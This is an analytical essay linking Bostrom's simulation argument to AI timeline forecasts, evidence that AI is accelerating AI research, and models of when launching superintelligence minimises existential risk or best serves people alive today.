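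Bostrom describes several ways the first possibility could be true, and thinks the most natural is that civilisations destroy themselves with some powerful and dangerous technology. His example is molecular nanotechnology in the form of tiny self-replicating robots that feed on organic matter, which someone malicious could use to kill all life on a planet. Such a technology would be a barrier that could plausibly affect nearly every civilisation, since the laws of physics that make it dangerous are presumably the same for all of them.

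In another version, a civilisation stays at or slightly above our present level for a long time and then goes extinct. Bostrom mentions it to show that the first possibility doesn't imply imminent doom. But the stay would have to last 24,000 years at a risk of 10% per century, 252,000 years at 1%, and about 25 million years at the natural rate of 0.01%, which is many times as long as the genus *Homo* has existed. Practically every civilisation would also have to stay that long. Bostrom says that the second possibility requires a strong convergence among advanced civilisations, because a few enthusiasts could run huge numbers of simulations. A long stay needs a similar convergence among less advanced civilisations, because a few that moved on quickly would account for most of f_P.

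Technological civilisation could also collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely. f_P could then be close to zero without humans going extinct, so the wording about extinction is too narrow as well as too loose.

### The people in civilisations that never mature

Bostrom's formula used one average population, H, for all civilisations, so H cancelled out. Bostrom and Kulczycki showed that this was a mistake in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011). An ancestor-simulation reproduces the history of a civilisation that matured, so it contains as many people as that history did. The people outside simulations also include everyone in the civilisations that failed, which might have had many more people than the ones that matured.

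This case follows the pattern of their counterexample, with different numbers. Of a hundred civilisations, 99 mature after 100 billion people have lived in each, and each of the 99 runs a thousand ancestor-simulations. The other civilisation never matures, but a billion billion people live in it. The original formula puts f_sim at 99.9%, but the true figure is about 1%. Nearly all civilisations mature, all the mature ones run simulations, and nearly everyone lives outside a simulation, so all three possibilities are false.

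A corrected formula needs one more quantity. Let R be the average population of all civilisations, counted over their whole history before the posthuman stage, divided by the average for the civilisations that run simulations. Then:

f_sim = (f_P × K) / (f_P × K + R)

The wait now affects R as well as f_P. Under constant attrition, a long wait makes R small. At a risk of 10% per century, the average civilisation lasts less than ten centuries, while the rare ones that mature last through the entire wait, so many more people are born in them. Bostrom and Kulczycki note that about 100 billion people have been born so far. If another 100 billion are born every century, R is about 0.04, and the wait needed to bring f_sim down to 1% rises from 240 centuries to 271.

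R is large when the civilisations that fail are long-lived, as in Bostrom's version where they stay near our present level for a long time. If R were a million, f_sim would be only 1% even if as many as 1 in 99,000 civilisations matured. A long, populous stagnation could therefore keep most people outside simulations even if far more civilisations matured than the table above allows.

Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two independent repairs. The simpler one assumes that civilisations which never run many simulations do not have astronomically larger populations than those which do. They use a factor of a million as an example. If the civilisations that run simulations have about 100 billion people each, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion for the assumption to fail. With a steady population of 20 billion, reaching that total would take five million generations, or about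 100 million years. Bostrom and Kulczycki think a species like ours would either die out or mature well before then. The natural hazard rate supports this. At 0.01% per century, the chance of lasting 100 million years is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The average civilisation would last about a million years, which makes R, the ratio of the two average populations, roughly 10,000.

In *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, a draft that tries to put both repairs into formal logic, Wehr (2017) found that the proof of this repair does not match its description. The description allows the populations to differ by a factor of a million, but the proof in the appendix allows a factor of only one millionth of the number of simulations that counts as "significant". Wehr calculated that the version described needs about 0.99 trillion simulations per interested civilisation if "very likely"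 and "almost certainly" mean 99% and "extremely small" means 1%.

A mature civilisation could still meet this requirement, since Bostrom's planet-sized computer could run a trillion ancestor-simulations in under two weeks. But the requirement weakens the argument's conclusion, because a civilisation that ran a billion simulations and then stopped would count as not running a significant number, which makes the second possibility easier to satisfy. With a threshold of a billion simulations, Wehr's formula allows a population ratio of only about 1,000. The ratio of 10,000 that follows from the natural hazard rate would need a threshold of about ten billion.

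Wehr complains more broadly that the argument is persuasive partly because its vague terms can be read strictly in one place and leniently in another. Weaker conclusions need far fewer simulations. If the populations are equal and at least half of posthuman civilisations run more than 200 ancestor-simulations each, then either at least 99% of civilisations fail or we are more likely than not to be living in a simulation.

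The other repair uses what we know about our own place in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki rank people by how close their birth was to the invention of the first processor with a speed of at least one megahertz. Only one person in any civilisation's history can have rank one billion. Someone who knows they have that rank can then ask where people who know this about themselves live. A civilisation that takes 100 million years to mature contains no more of these people than one that matures within a century. The slower civilisation's huge later population is therefore irrelevant, so R is close to one and the 240-century figure stands.

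Wehr objects that we have relevant evidence besides our birth rank. We know, for instance, that we live on a single planet where several nations hold thermonuclear weapons. If that knowledge is more common in civilisations that destroy themselves, people who have it are less likely to be in simulations than their birth rank alone suggests. Bostrom and Kulczycki require that we have no other information showing that we are outside a simulation, but they don't consider the risk of self-destruction in their example.

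Wehr is right about the principle, but the size of the correction depends on how strong the evidence is. Suppose 99.9% of civilisations fail and K is a billion, so that people inside simulations outnumber the rest by a million to one. If evidence like ours were a thousand times more common in civilisations that fail than in those that run simulations, the majority would still be a thousand to one. Nuclear weapons would have to be an almost infallible sign of doom to reverse it. (Signs of our own progress towards maturity are evidence too, and they point the other way.)

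### From fractions to credences

The formula gives the share of people who live in simulations if we know f_P and K. We know neither, so we need some way to divide our credence among the three possibilities. Bostrom suggested a roughly even split in 2003. In the later FAQ, he says only that each possibility deserves some non-negligible probability.

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, merges the first two possibilities into a single "physical hypothesis". Whether civilisations fail to mature or mature and lose interest, he reasons, the result is that nobody creates simulated people. He gives this hypothesis and its rival, that such simulations do exist, a prior probability of one half each. If there are no simulations, we certainly live outside one. If there are N_sim of them, our chance of being outside is 1/(N_sim + 1). Averaging the two cases gives:

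probability that we live outside a simulation = 1/2 + 1/(2 × (N_sim + 1))

The chance that we live in a simulation is therefore always below 50%, however many simulations there are.

This result depends heavily on merging two of the possibilities into one. Bostrom's even three-way split gives the same two possibilities two thirds of the credence instead of half, although nothing about the world has changed. Kipping accepts that even odds may be too generous to the simulation hypothesis, because it is the more complex of the two hypotheses. Fixing the odds in advance also means that the length of the wait has no effect, so one century and a thousand centuries both give a probability of one half.

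The number of civilisations matters once we add the wait back into Kipping's model, which has a single civilisation at the base of reality. Suppose that civilisation faces a 10% risk of destruction per century for 100 centuries before it matures, and will certainly run simulations if it does. The probability that any simulations exist is then 1 in 38,000, and the chance that we live in one can be no higher. With trillions of such civilisations, some would almost certainly mature, and the same survival chance would put f_sim at 99.996%. On this reasoning, a poor chance of survival is a good reason to doubt that we live in a simulation only if there are few other civilisations.

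Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that a small chance of maturity can be enough even for a single civilisation. He first assumes that we do not live in a simulation, so that we can take our evidence about physics, computing and human prospects at face value. We then estimate the expected number of people like us inside simulations for each one outside. Thomas proves that the odds that we live in a simulation are at least as high as this expected ratio, provided that we have no other relevant evidence about which group we belong to. If humanity has a 1 in 38,000 chance of maturing and would then run a billion simulations, the expected ratio is about 26,600, so the odds that we live in a simulation are at least 26,600 to one, even though the most likely number of simulations is zero.

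Kipping and Thomas reach opposite answers from the same survival chance because they use it for different probabilities. In Kipping's model, 1 in 38,000 is the probability that simulations exist, before we take into account whether we live in one. For Thomas, it is the probability that our descendants will run them, given that we live outside one. Kipping's model implies that if we live outside a simulation, humanity's chance of ever running a billion of them is about 1 in 38 trillion, whatever our evidence about technology and risk suggests. Bostrom similarly concludes that unless we are in a simulation now, our descendants will almost certainly never run one.

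The disagreement also affects how to treat uncertainty about the wait. In Bostrom's formula, doubt about a fact that is the same for every civilisation does not raise f_P. If maturity takes either ten centuries everywhere or a thousand centuries everywhere, f_P is either high or practically zero, and we divide our credence between the two cases. Thomas's expected ratio averages over such possibilities. Suppose someone is almost certain that, if we live outside a simulation, maturity is a thousand centuries away, but sees a one-in-a-million chance that it is only ten. With K at a billion and a risk of 10% per century, that small chance would put the odds that they live in a simulation at about 350 to one.

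## How much risk accumulates before advanced AI arrives?

A civilisation that is 100 centuries from maturity at the pace of human research might be much closer if machines could do the research. At a background risk of destruction of 10% per century, its chance of surviving the 100 centuries would be 1 in 38,000. If AI arrived today and made all the remaining work go ten times as fast, the chance of surviving until maturity would rise to 35%. If the work went a hundred times as fast, it would rise to 90%.

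The wait for technological maturity has two parts: the time until advanced AI arrives, *T*₁, and the time from its arrival to maturity, *T*₂. Background risk accumulates over both, so with a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of surviving the wait is exp(−λ(*T*₁ + *T*₂)), leaving aside any danger from advanced AI itself.

### Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, gives some of the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the world's best human researchers with no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar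 work will arrive before 2028.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts change quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using. In August he still gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

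Users of Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, forecast when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The system must pass cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the median forecast was mid-2030 in February 2025. By early 2026 the median was 2033, with a 25% chance by 2029, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In July 2026 the site showed October 2032.

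The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, questioned a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Under the panel's definition, which Lee (2026) compares with others in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, artificial general intelligence (AGI) must outperform experts in the top tenth of their field at 90% of non-physical work and cost at most five times as much as a human. According to the institute's own account, the panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does.

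AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, provided that science continued without disruption. (TechBullion gives the date as 2040.) They gave a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116.

The last column of the table is arithmetic, at 10% per century from the end of 2026.

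| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Date | Background risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI could replace all of a company's AI researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 | About 0.1% |
| Metaculus | A system passes cognitive and robotics tests | Public announcement | October 2032 | 0.6% |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 | 2.1% |
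| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats top experts at 90% of non-physical work | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2.4% |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can take over every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2116 | 9% |

Averaging these dates would be a mistake, because nobody forecast any particular event for the midpoint of 2027 and 2050, which is about 2038. The forecasts could all be right if a company replaced its AI researchers with AI next year and progress in robotics and other professions was slow. Wording alone can move a date by decades. A machine able to do every task could presumably take over every occupation, yet researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected the automation of all occupations 69 years later than machines that could do every task. That gap is three times as long as the one between the dates given by the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting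 Research Institute's panel.

The forecasts' conditions also differ. The survival formula needs to know how long a civilisation would wait if nothing destroyed it first, so the AI Impacts condition suits it well. The AI Futures Project's date could be wrong without any catastrophe if governments or companies decided to slow down. Lee's article is mainly about "AGI 2027", a prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026* that has neither a definition nor a condition. Lee asks how anybody could score it a year from now.

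Recent experience slightly favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test, and forecasters who underestimate near-term progress may still be right about 2050.

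### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the AI model Claude. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to unreleased models' test scores. They used an index that combines results from many tests to compare the pace of improvement from March 2024 to October 2025 with the pace since then.

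Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimates overall that the pace of progress has about doubled, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

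This result is uncertain. The index consists of easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the data, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Outsiders also can't check the work properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that the redactions make checking harder, but says the details could help other companies go faster.

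In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gives these answers very little weight. Employees answered quickly, and a company doesn't advance 12 times as fast just because each employee finishes tasks sooner.

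Evidence from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggests a smaller effect. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) repeated the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress would probably lag behind measures such as the amount of code written, because research has many possible bottlenecks. In November, a second OpenAI post reported that the company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

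The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of models, but at only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Most of the main ideas behind the latest models still came from people. OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of an index by the research institute Epoch AI, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, although this compares one company's models with a trend across the whole field.

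Together, these reports make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research, but they don't establish that it has doubled the pace. The size of the speedup matters for the 2027 forecast. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, an outcome to which even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance. If the overall acceleration were 1.4 and AI still caused 80% of it, AI's factor would be about 1.3. Their median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027 when they fit their model to the 1.7 figure, but mid-2028 when they extend the trend in employees' self-reported productivity.

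Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. But according to a document published the day before, the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it.

The wait for advanced AI depends heavily on whether the pace of progress doubles once or keeps accelerating. If advanced AI is 20 years away at the old pace, a single doubling would cut the wait to ten years, and further doublings every year would cut it to three. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within about a year if the acceleration compounds. However, the money and computing power behind recent progress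 may not keep growing, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes sceptics' view that AI could transform many fields without a runaway acceleration.

### From advanced AI to technological maturity

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They start from the world's total research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the amount done by humans. In March 2025 they estimated that the computing power used in leading training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, and that better training methods and later refinements each added a roughly threefold gain in efficiency.

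This growth has little effect on the total while AI does only a small part of the research. If AI's contribution starts at 1% of human effort and grows tenfold each year, total effort rises by 9% in the first year, 82% in the second and 450% in the third. Research effort is not the same as progress, since discoveries may get harder, but increases this large could speed up progress even if returns diminish substantially.

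MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some fields to speed up more than others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology need mostly thought or simulation, so they could advance very quickly, but particle physics and drug development depend on slow or expensive experiments. Patients in a drug trial take time to respond, and a power station or particle accelerator takes years to build, however quickly AI designs it. AI systems doing research also need electricity and computers, so a shortage of either would limit how many could work at once.

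A small share of slow work can therefore account for almost all of the wait. Suppose that a tenth of the remaining 100 centuries is physical work that nobody can speed up, while AI does everything else a thousand times as fast. The wait would still be just over ten centuries, with a 35% chance of surviving it at 10% risk per century. Making AI think even faster would barely raise that chance, but if robots and better simulations made the physical work four times as fast, it would rise to 76%. MacAskill and Moorhouse think physical work is likely to speed up in this way, because they expect rapid technological progress to set off a rapid expansion of industry.

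Most economists expect growth far below the 22% a year needed to fit a century of 2% growth into a decade. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investor's newsletter, describes Ezra Karger and colleagues' 2026 survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Only the AI industry specialists expected economic growth above 4% a year, even if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030.

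The survey shows that people can expect fast AI progress without expecting a short wait for technological maturity. It doesn't rule out the possibility that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, because discoveries could come years before they affect national income, and the AI in the survey's scenario might not be able to replace researchers. Nobody knows how many centuries of progress at the present pace remain before maturity. If ten remain and each takes a decade, maturity would come a century after advanced AI.

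### Adding up the background risk

The table combines the two waits at a constant background risk of 10% per century. The figures are arithmetic, not forecasts.

| Wait for advanced AI | Risk before AI arrives | Total if maturity follows in 10 years | In 100 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 2.1% | 10.9% | 65.5% |
| 30 years | 3.1% | 4.1% | 12.8% | 66.2% |
| 100 years | 10% | 10.9% | 19% | 68.6% |
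| 1,000 years | 65.1% | 65.5% | 68.6% | 87.8% |

If advanced AI arrives within a few decades, its exact date makes little difference to the background risk. Bringing it forward from 2050 to 2027 would lower that risk by about 2.3 percentage points. Taking ten centuries rather than ten years to reach technological maturity after that would raise it by more than 60 points, but the debate about timelines is mostly about when advanced AI will arrive.

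A single date also leaves out the possibility that AI arrives very late. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, split into about 40% before 2050 and 40% in the next half-century. The remaining 20% is for later or never. The waiting times in the table below are assumptions.

| When advanced AI arrives | Probability | Assumed wait | Background risk during the wait | Contribution to total |
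|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 40% | 12 years | 1.3% | 0.5 points |
| 2050 to 2100 | 40% | 45 years | 4.6% | 1.9 points |
| After 2100 | 20% | 200 years | 19% | 3.8 points |

The total risk is 6.2%, whereas using only the headline date of 2050 would give 2.4%. Late arrival has a probability of one in five but accounts for 62% of the risk. If the wait in those cases were 1,000 years instead of 200, the total would be 15%, and late arrival would account for 85% of it.

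Even someone who expects AI very soon can face most of their background risk in the unlikely case that it takes much longer. Suppose they give a 90% chance to a wait of three years and a 10% chance to a wait of 1,000 years, perhaps because the present approach to AI might fail completely. Their total risk is 6.8%, slightly more than for someone who is certain that AI will take 60 years. About 96% of that risk comes from the 1,000-year case.

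### Does the background risk stay the same while we wait?

Less advanced AI could make other hazards worse. Bostrom said in 2024 that if somebody finds a civilisation-ending technology before superintelligence arrives, intermediate AI is its most likely source. A constant rate of 10% per century could therefore understate the risk in the years leading up to advanced AI.

The best estimates are for biological risk. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of them did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests suggested that a model released in April 2025 might already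 have reached it. The estimate fell to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

An epidemic on that scale would fall far short of extinction, so the fivefold increase is only a loose guide to existential risk. As an illustration, suppose that half of the background hazard is biological and that AI multiplies this half by five. The total hazard then triples, which raises the risk per century from 10% to 27% and the risk over a 30-year wait from 3.1% to 9%. If safeguards limit the increase in the biological half to a third, as in the experts' estimates, the 30-year risk is 3.6%.

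Whether an earlier arrival reduces the risk depends on when the dangerous period begins and how long it lasts. Suppose the hazard rises to three times its usual level only in the last ten years before advanced AI, whenever it arrives. A 30-year wait then carries a risk of 5.1%, and a ten-year wait a risk of 3.1%. The shorter wait avoids 20 years of ordinary risk but still includes all ten dangerous years. To shorten the dangerous period, developers would have to move more quickly from AI that can help design a pathogen to AI that can help stop one. OpenAI cites the prospect of such defences, including AI that helps protect critical infrastructure, as a reason to automate research.

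Nuclear risk might also change because leaders would have less time to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century of progress in a decade by imagining the twentieth century at ten times the speed. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum, and there is more than one nuclear close call a year. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the actual negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

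If crises kept pace with technological progress, an accelerated decade would contain a century's worth of them, and the risk over that decade would be 10%, compared with 1% at a constant annual rate. If leaders had so little time to respond that the hazard from each crisis doubled, the risk would be 19%. Both figures probably assume too many crises, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect politics to speed up much less than technology. Elections, treaties and rivalries between states would continue at roughly their old pace, while weapons changed every few months.

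## Does earlier AI lower the total risk once the danger of AI itself is counted?

Advanced AI could shorten the wait for technological maturity, but it could also destroy the civilisation that builds it. This danger is mainly a step risk, which a civilisation faces once however long it has waited. If *s* is that risk and *T* is the wait for advanced AI in centuries, the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is:

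exp(−λ*T*) × (1 − *s*)

The table gives this chance at a background risk of 10% per century. The figures are arithmetic, not forecasts.

| Wait for advanced AI | *s* = 1% | *s* = 10% | *s* = 50% | *s* = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 98% | 89% | 49% | 25% |
| 30 years | 96% | 87% | 48% | 24% |
| 100 years | 89% | 81% | 45% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 years | 35% | 31% | 17% | 9% |

If the wait is only a few decades, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on *s*. With a ten-year wait, raising *s* from 10% to 50% lowers that chance by 40 percentage points, while cutting the background risk from 10% to 1% per century raises it by less than one point. The background risk matters as much as *s* only when the wait lasts for centuries.

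### When does the danger of AI cancel the gain?

A civilisation gains from AI if the background risk it avoids is greater than the risk AI adds. If AI brings maturity forward by *D* centuries, the two are equal when the transition risk *s* is 1 − exp(−λ*D*), the cumulative background risk over the time saved. If the background risk is 10% per century, saving one century offsets a transition risk of up to 10%, and saving 6.6 centuries offsets up to 50%.

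If the background risk is high, a civilisation that would otherwise wait 100 centuries for maturity can improve its odds by developing AI early, even if AI is very likely to destroy it. Without AI, its chance of reaching maturity is 1 in 38,000. If AI arrived now with a 99% risk of destruction, and maturity followed a century later, the chance would be 0.9%, about 340 times higher. But at a background risk of 0.1% per century, the low end of what the superforecasters' answers imply, the total risk over 100 centuries is only 9.5%, so a transition risk of 10% would more than cancel the gain.

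Few people propose that humanity should never build advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think disaster is almost certain on the present course, and they want an indefinite global ban. Yet Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The practical disagreement is therefore about when to build it, which depends on how large *s* is and how fast it can fall.

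### How large is the risk from AI?

Published estimates of *s* range from well under 1% to near certainty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%, and a 25% estimate from the forecasting group Samotsvety. Experts in a 2014 survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), were asked to assume that machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person. On average, they gave an 18% chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe. The averages for the four groups surveyed ranged from 6% to 24%, and the most-cited AI researchers averaged 8%.

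The highest figure in the table below comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Its worked example gives a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed, and about 40% if the government limits the risk each company may take. The project offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain how hard it will be to make AI safe.

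| Estimate | Risk from AI | Outcome | Chance of surviving a ten-year wait and the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | Extinction | 98.6% |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Medians of 5–10% | Extinction or a comparable disaster | 89–94% |
| Ord | 10% over a century | Existential catastrophe | 89% |
| 2014 survey of experts | 18%, given human-level AI | Existential catastrophe | 81% |
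| Samotsvety | 25% by 2100 | AI takeover | 74% |
| AI Futures Project, with risk limits | About 40% | AI takeover | 59% |
| AI Futures Project, full speed | 75% | AI takeover | 25% |

The last column treats each figure as *s*, the risk if advanced AI arrives. This understates *s* for forecasts that end in 2100, because they include the possibility that advanced AI does not arrive by then. If the chance of arrival this century is 80%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects, Samotsvety's 25% would correspond to an *s* of about 31%, and Ord's 10% to about 12.5%.

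The outcomes differ too, since a takeover that left people alive but powerless would not count as extinction.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models whether rival states should pause, uses a risk of 15%. It bases this partly on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes. Those shares show that such worries are common in the field, but they don't establish a figure of 15%, because the average estimate could be much lower or higher depending on what the other researchers think and how far above 10% the worried ones' estimates are.

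Someone unsure which estimate of *s* to believe can average them, weighted by how plausible each one is. This works because a civilisation goes through the transition only once, so its chance of survival falls in direct proportion to *s*. Averaging would be a mistake for the background risk, which recurs throughout a long wait. A person who gives equal credence to 1% and 75% should use 38%. Doubting the pessimists is not enough to make the danger small, because even a one in five credence in the 75% figure adds 15 percentage points to *s*.

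### When does delay help?

Waiting may make AI safer if people use the time to prepare. Delay then has a benefit, the fall in *s*, and a cost, the background risk during the extra time. If λ is now the hazard rate per year, the chance of success after *t* years is exp(−λ*t*) × (1 − *s*). Differentiating this shows that the chance rises with further delay when:

yearly fall in *s* > (1 − *s*) × λ

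The factor (1 − *s*) appears because a background catastrophe deprives a civilisation of its future only if the transition would have gone well. The more dangerous AI is, therefore, the less a year's delay has to lower *s* to be worthwhile. At a background risk of 10% per century, the delay must lower *s* by about 0.1 percentage points if *s* is 10%, but by only 0.026 points if *s* is 75%.

Long delays are harder to justify. If *s* starts at 10%, a ten-year delay lowers the total risk only if it brings *s* below 9.05%. A century's delay would at best break even, and only if AI became perfectly safe, because the background risk over that century is also 10%.

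Bostrom cites a minimal model that Binder published in 2021, which has the same condition in another form. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. If preparation lowers *s* continuously at a constant proportional rate *r*, this happens when *s* reaches λ/(λ + *r*).

Suppose the risk from launching AI, *s*, falls by a tenth of its current value every year, and the background risk is 10% per century. It is then best to launch when *s* has fallen to about 1%. From a starting risk of 10%, this means waiting 22 years, which raises the chance of success from 90% to 97%. From a starting risk of 50%, it means waiting 37 years, which raises the chance from 50% to 95%. If *s* fell by only a hundredth of its value each year, waiting would stop being worthwhile at about 9.5%, so a civilisation that started at 10%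 should wait only five years.

An essay from 2022 on AI timelines and existential risk instead assumes that safety research makes steady progress. Its author guesses that AI built that year would have carried a 50% risk, and that each year of research would remove one percentage point. If the only other dangers were state risks such as natural hazards, nuclear war and environmental damage, which the essay puts at 0.003% a year, a year's delay would do about 300 times as much good as harm. Even if those risks were 10% per century, it would be worth waiting the full 50 years for the AI risk to reach zero, with a 95% chance of success.

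One critic of the essay doubted that the last few points of risk would be as easy to remove as the first. The author replied that a growing number of researchers might offset diminishing returns, and that research might become more relevant as AI gets closer to its final form. Nobody has enough data to settle this. If diminishing returns outweigh these effects, a civilisation should launch sooner than the straight line implies and accept some remaining risk.

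The essay's best argument for speed is about the order in which technologies arrive. Using Ord's figures, it puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other future technologies at about 8% this century, almost as high as his figure for AI. If safe AI came first, it could help people survive these other technologies, which they would otherwise have to face without it. Suppose that a technology with a 1 in 30 risk is about to arrive, and that advanced AI would remove this risk if it came first. Delaying AI until afterwards would then reduce the total risk only if it lowered *s* from 10% to below 6.9%, however short the delay.

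The delay condition leaves out several other things, including any effect of less advanced AI on the background hazard. If such AI tripled that hazard, *s* would have to fall by almost 0.3 points a year, instead of 0.1, to meet the condition. Time alone doesn't make AI safer, so a delay that nobody uses for preparation only adds risk.

The condition also applies to only one year at a time, so it can miss the value of a longer delay. Suppose *s* stays at 10% for ten years and then a breakthrough halves it. Waiting ten years raises the chance of success from 90% to 94%, even though waiting only one year is a mistake.

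### The best date for people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper is the most detailed treatment of the timing question, but its goal is to find the launch date that gives people alive today the longest or best lives, not the one that minimizes total risk. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since 170,000 people die every day without it.

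His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *s* is the risk that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *s*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

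*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then assumes that the risk falls by a constant percentage each year, as in the calculation above. But the danger of waiting is now ordinary death, at 2.5% a year, which is 24 times the hazard rate of a 10% background risk per century. The table compares the paper's best waiting times for existing people with those that maximise the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition, calculated with a background risk of 10% per century. Both sets of times assume superintelligence is available immediately.

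| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait from 20%, for existing people | Best wait from 20%, for survival | Best wait from 50%, for existing people | Best wait from 50%, for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its value | None | 74 years | None | 165 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years | 9.4 years | 37 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |

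The best launch dates for the two goals therefore differ most when safety improves slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current value each year, existing people should want an immediate launch, because most of them would die before the risk fell much. A civilisation that wants to reach maturity should wait more than 150 years. If safety improves very quickly, both goals favour a short delay.

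Bostrom acknowledges that an impersonal view, which also counts people who might live in the future, would need a separate analysis. He planned to include one but left it for later work. His 2003 paper on delayed technological development showed that even very long delays can be best on that view if they lower existential risk. The preference for speed depends on whose lives count, as *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, had already noted. Even among people alive today, the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy.

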